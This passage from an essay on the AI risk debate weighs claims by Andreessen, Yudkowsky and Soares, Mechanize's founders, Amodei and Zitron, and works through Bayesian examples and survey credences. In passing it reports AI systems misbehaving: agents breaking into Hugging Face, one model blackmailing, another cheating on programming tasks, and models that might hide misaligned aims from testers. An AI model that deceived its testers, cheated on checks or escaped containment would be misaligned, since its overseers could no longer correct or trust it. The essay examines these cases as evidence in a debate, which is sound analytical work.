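| Developers expose other people to the risk | No change | Higher for developers' claims of safety | Sets what happens if evidence is missing | Developers do more of it and pay for it |
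| More people argue for one side | Discount the number of arguments and believers | No change | No change | More on developing the neglected side |
| The speaker gains if others agree | Discount the speaker's unsupported word | No change | No change | More, until somebody independent has checked |

A rule about how hard to check a claim can turn into a rule about how much to believe it. Navaie wants researchers to scrutinise every safety claim as though it were false, which is a reasonable way to look for mistakes. But he also writes that passing a safety test may be evidence that a model is deceiving its testers.

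Suppose a tester thinks there is a 20% chance that a model is misaligned. She thinks a misaligned model would fail her test half the time and a well-behaved one 5% of the time. A failure should raise her estimate to 71%, and a pass should lower it to about 12%. If she thinks a misaligned model could always hide its aims, a pass should raise her estimate only slightly, to about 21%. A pass could be strong evidence of deception only if well-behaved models usually failed.

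Douglas suggests watching whether a person's claims change when new evidence reduces the uncertainty. If they don't, either he cares almost only about one kind of error, or he is using his values in place of evidence. She advises against relying on him in either case. A skeptic would fail this test if he found the Hugging Face break-in reassuring because people contained the agents, but would have been just as reassured if no agent had ever broken out.

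## Accusations of double standards in public debate

Douglas distrusts people whose claims stay the same whatever the evidence. In public debates about AI, people accuse one another of a related fault, demanding proof from opponents that they don't demand from themselves. The accusation is fair if someone lays down a rule, breaks it when arguing for their own side, and can't point to a relevant difference between the two cases. Proving it doesn't settle who is right about AI, because an inconsistent person can still be right, as when a smoker tells his son not to smoke.

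### Andreessen's testable hypothesis

In June 2023 the investor Marc Andreessen published an essay on the website of his venture capital firm, a16z, which invests in AI companies. He called warnings of human extinction from AI unscientific, and asked what hypothesis the people giving them wanted to test, what would falsify it, and how anyone would know that a danger zone was near. He thought they had little answer except that nobody can prove extinction won't happen.

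These are good questions, and they apply equally to Andreessen's own forecasts. Prakash (2023) quoted his prediction that every child will have an AI tutor that is "infinitely patient" and infinitely knowledgeable. *Marc Andreessen's vision of the digital daemon* (Carrigan, 2024) reproduced part of his list of benefits, which includes curing all diseases and travelling between the stars. Neither prediction has a date, so nothing that happens by 2040 could refute them.

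His claim about jobs is easier to test. He says technology doesn't destroy jobs "and never will", and points out that by late 2019, after two decades of alarm about outsourcing and automation, the world had more jobs at higher wages than ever. A long fall in employment caused by AI would refute him. But he also says that if AI replaced all existing human labour, prices would collapse and entrepreneurs would hire people and AI for new industries. If AI took those jobs too, he says, the cycle would repeat. Because he treats even the loss of every job as a step towards more jobs, it would be hard to prove him wrong while the losses were happening.

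Andreessen is also sure that AI won't decide to kill people. He calls the idea a "category error" because a machine isn't alive and has no more goals than a toaster. If he means that machines have no inner life, he may be right, but they don't need one to be dangerous. The OpenAI agents that broke into Hugging Face didn't need one to do it. If he means that machines won't behave as though they had goals, he needs the kind of evidence he asks of pessimists.

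Andreessen could reply that past technologies have a long record of benefits, while none has caused extinction. That record justifies expecting AI to do a lot of good, but not expecting it to cure every disease, which no technology has done. He could also say that he was answering people who wanted bans on AI development, or even airstrikes on data centres, and it is fair to require strong evidence for such measures. But he too demands action when he calls developing and spreading AI a moral obligation, and he doesn't say how to test the benefits that would justify it.

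In "Why AI Will Save the World", Marc Andreessen is inconsistent about motives. He says that impugning them isn't enough, then suggests that anyone who receives a salary or grant to spread alarm about AI is probably a "Bootlegger", his word for people who profit from restrictions that others sincerely want. By the same rule, readers should discount Andreessen's reassurances, because he invests in AI.

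Gary Marcus, a cognitive scientist who often criticises AI companies, raised a similar objection to Andreessen's later "Techno-Optimist Manifesto". In *Anyone catch Marc Andreessen's "Techno-Optimist" Manifesto?*, he mocked its "absolute certainty" and noted that it cited 56 allies and nobody who disagreed. Andreessen has since applied at least one doubt to both camps. In a16z's *Marc Andreessen on AI Winters and Agent Breakthroughs* (2026), he says that utopians and "doomers" both expect change to come faster than it will in a messy world of eight billion people.

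### The charge that nothing could refute the pessimists

Matthew Barnett, Ege Erdil and Tamay Besiroglu founded Mechanize, a company whose long-term goal is to automate all valuable work. In *Unfalsifiable stories of doom* (2025), they ask much the same questions as Andreessen, but more carefully, about Yudkowsky and Soares's book. They argue that a theory about how training shapes AI should make predictions that people can test on existing AI, and they agree that demanding a hostile superintelligence as proof would be unreasonable.

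Yudkowsky and Soares predict that current training methods will give AI systems alien preferences. In an online appendix they list six kinds of evidence, including blackmail by one of Anthropic's models, cheating on programming tasks by another, and the chatbot Grok calling itself "MechaHitler". Barnett and colleagues answer that these are all human vices, and that Hitler himself was human. They add that millions of people use AI every day and rarely, if ever, catch it plotting to kill everyone. They compare the suspicion to believing, without specific evidence, that a colleague who brings cookies to the office is trying to poison people, which is possible but not something anyone should believe.

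Yudkowsky and Soares call friendly behaviour weak evidence, because companies train their models to be friendly, but count unfriendly behaviour as evidence for their view. This need not be a double standard, because behaviour that training discourages is more revealing, much as an admission against interest is. Suppose a model with alien drives would misbehave in 5% of tests and a harmless one in 1%. Someone who starts out 50% confident that a model has alien drives should drop to 49% after one clean test, but rise to 83% after one bad one.

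But the clean tests add up. If they were independent, a hundred in a row would bring her credence below 2%. Yudkowsky and Soares can reply that the tests aren't independent, since a model good at seeming friendly would pass them all. In that case they should say what else would lower their credence. Barnett and colleagues complain that the two men didn't foresee how easily companies would make language models act friendly. They also complain that whenever evidence seems to go against the two men, they say their theory always allowed for it, and this is partly fair even if the theory is true.

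Barnett and colleagues, however, have trouble following their own rule. They count misbehaviour that looks human as support for a "human drives" theory, but set aside the alien-looking misbehaviour that strange prompts can produce, because they see no reason why a superintelligent system would face hostile inputs. This is an odd assumption, since people already try to jailbreak chatbots. A model that learned from human writing will usually misbehave in ways that some human has, so little evidence could count against their theory. They also object to arguing from dragons and an imaginary AI company, but support their own case with a future race of genetically enhanced people who could defeat everybody else.

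Barnett and colleagues can point to a relevant difference. Their claim that developers can fix problems as they appear has a track record in cars, planes and OpenAI's models from GPT-1 to GPT-5, while the claim that humanity will get only one try at aligning a superintelligence has no track record and couldn't have one. But the record covers only systems too weak to overpower anyone. To extend it to more powerful systems, Barnett and colleagues predict a long middle period in which AI, like Microsoft, can't easily be shut down but also can't conquer the world. This forecast of gradual change needs defending in the same way as the forecasts of slow progress.

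On the Effective Altruism Forum, where the essay was also posted, one reader said that some dangerous behaviour might not appear until AI was very capable, so its absence now doesn't refute an argument that predicts it later. Another disputed the essay's main technical claim. Barnett and colleagues say that developers have much finer control over a network than evolution had over humans, because training adjusts every connection, while evolution could shape humans only through the genome. The reader replied that developers choose only a simple scoring rule and a simple procedure for updating the network, and that both would easily fit in a genome.

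A third reader wished the essay had addressed a better argument, that even a superintelligence that wasn't alien would be a disaster if it pursued anything other than what people collectively want. Someone else defended the essay, saying that alien preferences are central to Yudkowsky and Soares's case and that an argument without them would be somebody else's. That defence works if the essay is only a criticism of their book, but the essay begins as an answer to pessimists in general. Carlsmith's six premises, for example, don't mention alien preferences.

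The readers also questioned the financial motives on both sides. One found it hard to trust an essay against AI doom from a company trying to speed AI up. Another replied that MIRI pays Yudkowsky $600,000 a year and would probably lose its donors if he announced that the risk was low. Barnett rejected the accusation against Yudkowsky, who he thought could easily earn as much elsewhere, and conceded that he himself stood to profit far more from his own views. In his defence, he said he had publicly argued against AI pause proposals since at least 2023, before he planned to start a company.

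### Amodei and the hidden assumptions

Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, criticised both sides in his January 2026 essay *The Adolescence of Technology*. He rejects the view that AI systems do only what people ask, because Anthropic and others have seen them do otherwise. He also rejects the view that AI systems will inevitably seek power and destroy humanity. He says people who hold this view mistake a vague conceptual argument with "many hidden assumptions" for definitive proof.

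Amodei also applies this rule to reassuring arguments. Some people, including Belrose, expect many AI systems to keep one another in check. Amodei answers that companies train their systems in similar ways, so the systems may all fail together, and that a few misaligned ones could do great damage if attack is easier than defence.

Dario Amodei is less sceptical of his own hopes than of the pessimists' argument. Zvi Mowshowitz's *On The Adolescence of Technology* quotes Harlan Stewart's complaint about how the AI industry usually answers critics. Stewart says its leaders predict superhuman minds within a few years, yet suggest that this leaves time to make them safe by trial and error. Amodei thinks powerful AI could be only one or two years away, though it could take much longer. If it does come that soon, the assumption that there will be enough time for trial and error needs at least as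 much defence as any part of the pessimists' argument.

Stewart also accuses the industry of reversing the burden of proof by asking critics for definitive proof of disaster before it will change course. This is partly unfair to Amodei, who says a national security official might rightly call powerful AI the most serious threat in a century, and who wants companies to act voluntarily now. He asks for more evidence only before governments impose costly restrictions, which is a normal standard for acting. But he is also building the technology, and the more dangerous he says it is, the more he owes other people an argument for going ahead. Mowshowitz adds that Anthropic has called for narrow measures when arguing against bills that were already narrow, such as California's AI safety bill SB 1047.

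Most of the debate about the essay concerns whether the pessimists' case depends on a hidden assumption that an AI would be "monomaniacally focused on a single, coherent, narrow goal". Amodei says that real models are psychologically much more complicated. MIRI called the idea that pessimists assume this a common misconception, and Mowshowitz called it a straw man. Yudkowsky said he had used examples of machines with one goal, such as making paperclips, only because they are easier to describe. He argued that a superintelligence that wanted paperclips, staples and giant clocks would be just as dangerous, because it would need the same resources.

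Amodei has a defence, because a machine with a hundred simple goals can act as single-mindedly as a machine with one. If each goal brings less extra satisfaction as the machine achieves more of it, then once the machine has plenty of staples and clocks, it will spend nearly everything on whichever goal loses its appeal most slowly. Amodei doubts that AI will pursue any set of goals so relentlessly, and Yudkowsky doesn't address that doubt in his remark about the number of goals. Mowshowitz does address it. He expects a sufficiently advanced AI to outgrow its psychological complexity and act optimally, as he thinks people do when they master a narrow field. He adds that power would be useful even to an AI that followed moral rules instead of maximising anything.

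Amodei described the pessimists' view badly. He was right that it depends on a disputed premise but wrong to call that premise hidden, since pessimists argue for it openly.

Amodei also unfairly accuses some pessimists of using language "reminiscent of religion or science fiction", without naming them, so nobody can check. Mowshowitz points out that Amodei's own essay opens with a quotation from *Contact*, a novel by Carl Sagan. He then asks readers to imagine a country of 50 million people inside a data centre, each more capable than any Nobel Prize winner and able to think ten times as fast as humans. The same objection would therefore apply to his own forecast.

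### Zitron and the burden on skeptics

People on all sides of the AI debate compare their opponents to religious believers. Andreessen called the AI risk movement an apocalypse cult, and Barnett and colleagues called Yudkowsky and Soares's method closer to theology than science. Some critics of the AI industry make the same comparison about its enthusiasts. In *The ugly pathologisation of 'AI boosters'*, Carrigan (2025) objected when the writer Audrey Watters, whose work he otherwise admires, said that arguing with AI boosters was like arguing with "addicts or cultists". Someone who demands evidence from opponents while calling them incapable of responding to it has an excuse to ignore theirs.

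Watters was commenting on *How To Argue With An AI Booster*, an article by Ed Zitron, a widely read critic of the AI industry. Zitron complains of "a massive double standard" in which skeptics face constant demands to prove themselves, while optimists can take *AI 2027* seriously. By optimists he means people who expect AI to become enormously powerful, even if they fear it. His skeptics doubt AI's capabilities, so they differ from someone like Mitchell, who doubts that a superintelligence would be dangerous.

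*AI 2027* is a poor example for Zitron's purpose, because its writers gave dates and numbers and then publicly graded their own predictions. He has a better case against the futurist Ray Kurzweil. In a 2022 review of futurists' predictions, the programmer Dan Luu found that only 7% of a set of Kurzweil's predictions had come true, but people still cite the 86% accuracy figure that Kurzweil's admirers prefer.

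In the second half of 2026 Luu did the same for Zitron. Luu, in *Ed Zitron's AI prediction track record*, found that he had been wrong about nearly everything that could be checked, often while claiming to be certain:

- In November 2024 Zitron called Meta "kind of a dying company". Its revenue rose by 22% in 2025, to $201 billion, and by 30% in the first half of 2026.
- He said that Google's forecast of 500 million users for its Gemini chatbot was so unrealistic that its chief executive should be fired. Gemini reached 750 million.
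- In December 2024 he said that generative AI products had been "trapped in amber" for over a year, and in January 2026 that models were basically the same as a year before.

Luu admits that his article probably contains errors. He had ChatGPT pick the predictions, to avoid choosing only bad ones, and then removed those that were almost certain to come true, such as Zitron's forecast that OpenAI would either collapse or raise much more money. He says he has no particular financial interest in AI companies beyond ordinary investments.

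Zitron's defenders often answer that plenty of people who hyped AI were wrong too. Luu replies that he has criticised those people at length, and that their mistakes don't make Zitron's any smaller. Luu also noticed that Zitron came to think putting dates on his predictions wasn't very useful, and then made many more unfalsifiable ones. Andreessen's question about what would falsify the hypothesis is therefore as awkward for Zitron as for Andreessen.

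It is fair to ask more of some skeptical claims. One working example is enough to refute "AI can't do this", whereas "AI will do this one day" can survive any number of failures, so people who make sweeping denials should expect counterexamples. Piper complains in *Ed Zitron Is Not an A.I. Skeptic* that Zitron denies so many things at once, from AI's usefulness to its reported revenues, that nobody can sort his denials by plausibility. After several confident denials have failed, readers should trust the remaining ones less, though Zitron could be wrong about most of them and still be right that investors will lose their money.

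The same difference supports part of Zitron's complaint. Open-ended predictions of success can't be proven wrong, so the people who make them never have to explain a failed prediction, while skeptics who say "never" do. Zitron offers his own experience as evidence that journalists ask more of skeptics, but settling that question would require scoring a fair sample of predictions from both camps as patiently as Luu did.

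### Warnings that came to nothing

Some people dismiss warnings about AI because, they say, safety advocates panicked about models that took 10<sup>23</sup> calculations to train, then about models that took ten times as many, and nothing happened either time. Scott Alexander responds with a story about an experimental drug. A doctor warns that 100 milligrams might not be safe, but his patient takes it without harm. The doctor gives the same warning about 250 milligrams and then 500, and the patient is fine both times. The patient decides the doctor is a fraud, takes 1,000 milligrams, and dies.

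Alexander concludes that a prediction that something will happen eventually, and may happen now, hasn't failed if it doesn't happen now. He compares this to expecting Fidel Castro to die. Each year Castro survived was weak evidence that he was immortal, but nobody should have taken that evidence seriously.

One reader on Astral Codex Ten objected that the examples assume what the argument for AI catastrophe has to prove. Every drug is harmful at some dose and every human dies, but nobody has shown that AI becomes catastrophic at some level of ability. The objection is right, and a simple calculation shows how much it matters. Suppose someone gives a 50% chance that AI would cause a catastrophe at one of the next ten levels of ability, with each level equally likely, and a 50% chance that it never would. After three harmless levels, her credence in a catastrophe should fall from 50% to 41%,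 but her credence that the next level will cause one should rise from 5% to nearly 6%.

Harmless levels should reassure her a little about AI in general, without making the next step safer. The patient made the opposite mistake when he treated three harmless doses as proof that a much larger one would be harmless. If she had started out 99% sure of the catastrophe, three harmless levels would hardly have moved her, and ten would have refuted her. She can't stay 99% sure by adding more levels each time she runs out. Another reader pointed out that most old people who die in a given year are already ill, so an old man in average health is safer than the actuarial table suggests. Similarly, the absence of warning signs is good evidence if AI is likely to show them before it becomes catastrophic, but weak evidence if AI would hide them.

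Failed warnings are also surprisingly hard to find. When a reader asked for even one prediction of AI danger that had proved false, a critic of Alexander's post admitted having no idea where to find any.

Failed reassurances should be judged by the same rule as failed warnings, but the rule gives them different weights. Suppose Dana gives each of ten new AI models a 5% chance of causing a disaster, while Erik gives each of them 0.1%. Dana's estimates imply a 60% chance that all ten will be harmless, and Erik's imply 99%, so that outcome would favour Erik by only about 1.7 to 1. If a single model causes a disaster, that event alone favours Dana by 50 to 1, because Erik was more confident that the model would be harmless.

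A confident warning that fails counts just as heavily against the person who made it. If Dana had given one model a 90% chance of causing a disaster and it had proved harmless, the result would favour Erik by 10 to 1. Luu recalls that the biologist Paul Ehrlich said in 1970 that all important animal life in the sea would be extinct within ten years. Alexander's story about the doctor doesn't excuse this prediction, because Ehrlich gave a date and didn't hedge.

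Many people who remember Paul Ehrlich's failed predictions of mass famine forget the reassurances that also failed. In 2022, superforecasters thought AI was very unlikely to reach gold-medal level at the International Mathematical Olympiad by 2025, but it did. Theorists also soon overturned a 1999 assurance that a particle collider couldn't create black holes. These failures don't prove that later reassurances are false, just as Ehrlich's doesn't prove that later warnings are. But anyone who ignores warnings about AI because Ehrlich was wrong should also ignore forecasts of slow AI progress because the superforecasters were wrong.

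Some of Zitron's defenders say he is early, not wrong. That defense would work if he had said that AI's progress might stop this year and would surely stop one day, but he said it had already stopped.

### Which charges hold

| Charge | Does it hold? |
|---|---|
| Andreessen demands tests that his own forecasts fail | Yes for his distant benefits and his certainty that AI can't be dangerous in itself; only partly for jobs |
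| Yudkowsky and Soares have a theory that nothing could refute | Partly. They may give misbehaviour extra weight, but should say what would change their minds |
| Barnett and colleagues break their own rule about evidence | Partly. Their record of fixing problems is real, but stops short of systems that could overpower people |
| Money explains either side's view of the book | Unproven, and the accusation works equally well against both |
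| Amodei attacked a weak version of the pessimists' case | Yes about the single goal, no about relentless optimisation |
| Amodei faults others for sounding like science fiction while doing so himself | Yes |
| People ask more of those who doubt AI's abilities than of those who predict its triumph | Unproven in general, though undated predictions of triumph do escape checking |
| Zitron breaks the standard he wants for others | Yes |
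| People who cite failed warnings ignore failed reassurances | Yes for anyone who counts only the warnings; the weight of each failure depends on how confident the forecast was |

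## Working out a credence when both sides are discounted alike

A reader who holds the pessimists and the optimists to the same standard still has to arrive at a credence. Ord and colleagues' formula combines the probability from one argument with a fallback estimate in case that argument is unsound. With two opposed arguments, the reader has to allow for the chance that either is sound and the chance that both fail.

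### Two arguments at once

Suppose a pessimistic argument, if sound, implies a 90% chance of AI catastrophe, and an optimistic argument, if sound, implies a 1% chance. Fiona has studied both and thinks each, taken by itself, has a 30% chance of being sound. If she treats the arguments as unrelated, she can multiply these chances to get the probabilities of four cases.

| Which argument is sound | Chance | Chance after ruling out "both" |
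|---|---|---|
| Only the pessimistic one | 0.3 × 0.7 = 21% | 23% |
| Only the optimistic one | 0.7 × 0.3 = 21% | 23% |
| Neither | 0.7 × 0.7 = 49% | 54% |
| Both | 0.3 × 0.3 = 9% | Impossible |

"Sound" means here that the argument's figure is the right one, and 90% and 1% can't both be right. Fiona therefore drops the last case and divides the others by the 91% that remains. If neither argument is sound, she uses her fallback. With a fallback of 10%, her credence in catastrophe is:

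(0.21 × 0.9 + 0.21 × 0.01 + 0.49 × 0.1) ÷ 0.91 = 26%

The next table repeats the sum for other fallbacks and for people who trust one argument more than the other.

| Chance the pessimistic argument is sound | Chance the optimistic argument is sound | Result with a 2% fallback | With a 10% fallback | With a 50% fallback |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 30% | 30% | 22% | 26% | 48% |
| 10% | 60% | 5% | 8% | 24% |
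| 60% | 10% | 53% | 56% | 71% |

Fiona trusts the two arguments equally but doesn't arrive at 50%, because more than half of her credence goes to the case in which both fail. She could apply the same standards to both without trusting them equally, just as a teacher can mark two exams with the same answer key and give them different grades. If she examines both arguments equally carefully and finds worse flaws in the pessimistic one, the middle row is a fair result.

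But because of the top row, her credence would be 21% even with a fallback of zero. Anyone who gives each argument a 30% chance and puts the chance of catastrophe at 5% has therefore made a mistake.

She gives each argument a 30% chance of being right before comparing the two. If she had already allowed for the fact that only one can be right, she would not need to drop the case where both are. The chances would then be 30% for each argument and 40% for neither, and a 10% fallback would give her a credence of 31% instead of 26%.

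### What an extreme credence takes

Very high and very low credences leave little room for error. Suppose an argument would settle the question completely if it were sound. If a skeptic has such an argument for safety, his credence in catastrophe is his flaw probability times his fallback. If a pessimist has such an argument for catastrophe, his credence in survival is his flaw probability times one minus his fallback. The table shows how large the flaw probability can be before each loses his extreme view.

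| Fallback | To keep catastrophe below 1% | To keep catastrophe above 90% |
|---|---|---|
| 1% | Any flaw probability will do | Below about 10% |
| 10% | Below 10% | Below about 11% |
| 50% | Below 2% | Below 20% |

Real arguments aren't perfect, so the true limits are tighter. The fallback in this table also covers everything that could happen if the argument fails, including that the other side is right. A skeptic can have a 1% fallback without an argument for safety only if he thinks the pessimists' argument is almost certainly unsound. If that argument would make catastrophe 90% likely, giving it even a 1.2% chance of being sound puts his fallback above 1%.

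*The AI Risk Spectrum* (2025) lists published estimates of the chance of AI catastrophe by well-known people, from LeCun at under 0.01% to Yampolskiy at 99.9%, though they don't all refer to the same event. If each man falls back on 10% when his argument is flawed, he can hold his estimate only if the chance of a flaw is no more than about one in a thousand. That is the low end of the share of biomedical papers that Ord and colleagues' source expected journals to retract after close scrutiny, and biomedical researchers can run experiments on what they write about. LeCun could avoid this requirement by choosing a fallback of 0.01%, but then his view would rest on the fallback, and he would have to defend that instead.

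### Choosing the fallback

In the columns of Fiona's results, trust in the arguments seems to matter more than the fallback. But how far she should trust an argument depends partly on her starting credence. In the earlier example, where one in ten convincing arguments for true claims was flawed, a convincing argument for catastrophe multiplied the odds by ten and took someone from 5% to 34%. An equally convincing argument for safety divides the odds by ten and returns that person to exactly 5%.

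She can then work out how much to trust each argument. Catastrophe is coming in 5% of cases, and the pessimistic argument is sound in 90% of those, so she gives it a 4.5% chance of being sound. The optimistic argument is sound in 90% of the other 95%, so she gives it an 85.5% chance. She thought the two arguments equally well made and applied the same rule to both, yet she trusts the optimistic one 19 times as much. Someone who started at 50% would give each argument a 45% chance. The two people agree about everything in the arguments and disagree only about the fallback.

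If one argument is better made than the other, it still counts for more. If the optimistic argument had divided the odds by only three, the person who started at 5% would have ended at about 15%.

The main reason for a low fallback is that feared disasters seldom happen. Freitas-Groff's average probability of extinction within 50 years was 3.9% when he compared AI with threatening inventions and 6.7% when he compared it with newly arrived species. Someone who gave ten unrelated technologies a 10% fallback each would have to be 65% confident that at least one of them would end in catastrophe.

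Killing everyone is also much harder than killing many people. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026) points out that people live all over the planet, don't all depend on infrastructure to the same degree, and might adapt after modern institutions collapsed. A catastrophe could therefore kill billions without causing extinction. In Scripps News' *How AI could trigger the apocalypse, according to some researchers*, Eric Xing, a machine-learning professor with a doctorate in microbiology, compared making a deadly virus to building Lego without instructions. The sequence, the temperature and the order of steps all have to be right. These difficulties don't make a permanent loss of control unlikely, because that needn't kill anybody.

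One reason for a higher fallback is that Fiona uses it only when *both* arguments have failed, so she has lost her reason for expecting safety as well as her reason for expecting disaster. If the optimistic argument was that training gives AI good values, its failure is mildly bad news. Past inventions are also weaker evidence about AI than about inventions that do nothing until somebody uses them.

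A fallback as high as 50% is hard to reach this way. Suppose Fiona gives a 40% chance that AI gets far ahead of people this century, and a 50% chance of catastrophe if it does. Leaving aside the misuse of weaker systems, her fallback is 20%. With those odds, she could reach 50% only if she were certain that AI would get far ahead, and someone who has set aside every argument about AI has no grounds for that certainty. A fallback of a few percent for extinction, and of perhaps 5 to 20% for AI catastrophe as a whole, is easier to defend than 0.1% or 50%. Choosing a figure within that range still requires judging which past cases resemble AI.

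### Published credences

In December 2024 the research group AI Impacts surveyed 1,580 AI researchers, and published the results in September 2026. It asked how likely future AI advances were to cause human extinction or similarly permanent and severe disempowerment, without giving a date. According to Portfolio's *Nem csak a techcégek lázadói félnek* (2026), the median answer was 10% and the average 18.3%. Across three versions of the question, 51% of researchers gave at least 10%, and 26% gave at least 25%. *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (Grace, Stewart and colleagues, 2024) reported a median of 5% for the previous round, a year earlier.

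Only about one in ten of the researchers AI Impacts invited replied, and the sample probably has too few people from the leading AI companies, which now publish less at the conferences it drew on. Scientific American's *AI Survey Exaggerates Apocalyptic Risks* objected to the wording of a question in an earlier round. Wording does matter elsewhere in the survey, where researchers gave an even chance that machines would do every task better and more cheaply than people by 2042, but an even chance that machines would be able to automate every occupation only by 2098. The combined average for the three versions of the extinction question was 18.2%, almost the same as for the general version alone, but all three may share whatever fault the critics see.

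In May and June 2026, the Forecasting Research Institute asked its panel of AI experts how likely AI was to kill more than 10% of people within a five-year period before 2100. Its report, *Forecasting Major Risks from AI*, gives the median expert's answer as 2% if AI is still only a capable assistant by 2030, and 10% if it matches or surpasses the best people at mental and physical tasks by then. The same experts gave a 62% chance that AI would cause an event killing at least 50 people, or doing $100 billion of damage, by 2050. They seem to expect serious accidents but doubt that one will kill hundreds of millions.

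Some people who have worked at AI laboratories give much higher estimates. *Will AI kill us all—or just make mathematicians obsolete?* (2026) reports that Geoffrey Irving, formerly of Google DeepMind and OpenAI, put the risk of extinction at about 50%, and that Marcus Williams of OpenAI reportedly put it at 70% within three years if nobody regulates AI or coordinates a slowdown.

| Whose estimate | Event | Credence |
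|---|---|---|
| Skeptics in the eight-week debate of 2023, median | Extinction or a million-year collapse, by 2100 | 0.12% |
| Forecasting Research Institute's experts in 2026, median | AI kills over 10% of people within five years, before 2100 | 2% if progress is slow, 10% if rapid |
| AI researchers in December 2024 | Extinction or permanent, severe disempowerment, no date | Median 10%, average 18.3% |
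| Concerned group in the 2023 debate, median | Same as for the skeptics | 20% |
| Irving | Extinction, no date | About 50% |
| Marcus Williams | Extinction within three years, if nobody slows AI | 70% |
| Soares | AI ruins humanity within our lifetimes | Above 90% |

The table exaggerates the disagreement because the events it covers are so different. A person could consistently assign a probability of 0.5% to extinction by 2100 and 15% to a permanent loss of control at some later date.

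A median researcher who gives AI catastrophe a 10% chance can't also give each of Fiona's two arguments a 30% chance of being sound, since that would make the chance of catastrophe at least 21%. The researcher could reach 10% by giving the pessimistic argument a 10% chance of being sound and the optimistic one 60%, with about a 15% chance of catastrophe if neither is sound. Nobody knows whether researchers reason this way.

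The skeptics' 0.12% needs much stronger assumptions. If a sound pessimistic argument made catastrophe, as they narrowly define it, 90% likely, they could give that argument at most about a one in 750 chance of being sound. If it made loss of control likely but catastrophe only 20% likely, the limit would be about one in 170. Soares can't get above 90% from Fiona's pessimistic argument unless his fallback credence is also above 90%. Otherwise he needs an argument that makes ruin nearly certain, and with a 10% fallback, that argument can have at most an 11% chance of being flawed.

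### Errors that go together

Fiona multiplied the chances as if the two arguments failed independently, but opponents often share assumptions. Both might assume that today's training methods will also produce the most powerful systems, which Byrnes doubts. Suppose there is a 40% chance that a shared assumption is false and makes both arguments fail, and that each otherwise has a 50% chance of being sound. Each then still has a 30% chance of being sound, but the chance that both fail, after she rules out both being right, rises from 54% to 65%. Her result drops from 26% to 23% with a 10% fallback, and from 22% to 17% with a 2% fallback. The choice of fallback therefore matters more when the arguments have more in common.

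Agreement among many sources can mislead in the same way. *Large language models put existential risk from artificial intelligence at 10%* (2026) reports how 241 language models from 33 developers answered the AI Impacts question. Their median answer was 10%, and the middle 90% of answers lay between 3.5% and 15.8%, a far narrower spread than among human experts. Developers train these models on much of the same text, which probably includes earlier surveys, so their agreement is much weaker evidence than agreement among 241 independent opinions would be.

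People may also settle on 10% because it is a round number that sounds serious but not hysterical. Neel Nanda of Google DeepMind put the chance of extinction at 10% or more and called that absurdly high, according to SMARTmania's *Šance na vyhynutí lidstva existuje, tvrdí bývalý výzkumník velkých AI laboratoří*.

### Discounting the same doubt twice

A careful person can easily count the same doubt against an argument more than once. Suppose Fiona gives the pessimistic argument only a 10% chance because its conclusion is strange, chooses a 10% fallback partly for the same reason, and arrives at 8%. Then she halves the result because strange predictions usually fail. The strangeness can rightly lower both her trust in the argument and her fallback, because both are parts of one calculation, but the halving counts it again. A pessimist makes the same mistake if he adds ten percentage points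 at the end for dangers nobody has thought of, because his fallback should already include them.

Published credences may already include doubts about the premises, as Carlsmith's 5% does for each of his six. Discounting his figure again for doubtful premises would count those doubts twice. Readers still need to allow for mistakes in his list, such as a route to catastrophe that he left out, and these could raise the figure.

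### Ranges instead of single numbers

Many people feel that any single figure is falsely precise. In International Business Times' *Five Leading AI Experts Warn Superintelligence Could Kill Humans*, Hinton calls a 10% chance of AI killing everyone within a decade "not an unreasonable estimate" but adds that nobody knows how to estimate it. A range expresses this uncertainty better. If Fiona can't choose between fallbacks of 2%, 10% and 50%, she can report a credence between 22% and 48%.

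A range also shows how much a credence could change with further study, which a single figure doesn't. If a reliable weather service gives a 26% chance of rain, learning a little more about the arguments for rain won't change it much. Fiona's 26% would rise to 90% if she found out that the pessimistic argument was sound, and fall to 1% if the optimistic one was, so she has good reason to keep studying both arguments.

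Even with a range, Fiona needs a single figure when she has to decide something. Price notes that people who manage risks commonly have to work with imprecise and contested probabilities based on expert judgment, and that there is no alternative when doing nothing is itself a choice. If Fiona thinks her three fallbacks are equally likely, her overall credence is the average of the three results, 32%. That is nearer the bottom of her range than the top, but well above the result from the middle fallback alone. Wide ranges also have to apply to both sides. A skeptic who says that 90% could just as well be 10%, because nobody can know, has to put a range around his own 1% too.

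### Deferring to people who disagree

Fiona knows that many well-informed people reject her 26%, and she might move her estimate towards theirs. If she goes halfway to the researchers' average of 18%, she ends at 22%. This makes sense if they know things about AI that she doesn't. It makes less sense if they have read the same two arguments and simply trust them differently, because she has already taken those arguments into account.

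Her answer will also depend on whom she asks. Kestin and Soares's Harvard audience averaged 50.5% before the talk, while the researchers in the 2023 survey averaged 16.2%. Kestin and Soares think the gap is largely due to who chose to attend, the different populations, the two years of AI progress in between, and their own changes to the question. Researchers who answer a survey about AI's dangers may also be unusual, though nobody can say in which direction.

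Fiona's combined estimate also depends on how she averages the two groups. In the 2023 debate, the skeptics finished at 0.12% and the concerned group at 20%, which gives a simple average of about 10%. In odds, those estimates are about 1 to 832 and 1 to 4, and their geometric mean is about 1 to 58, or 1.7%. The simple average suits somebody who thinks one group is right but can't tell which. The geometric mean suits somebody who thinks both groups have misjudged the strength of the same evidence, in opposite directions and by a similar factor. The two results differ sixfold, so Fiona still has to make her own judgment about the dispute to choose between them.
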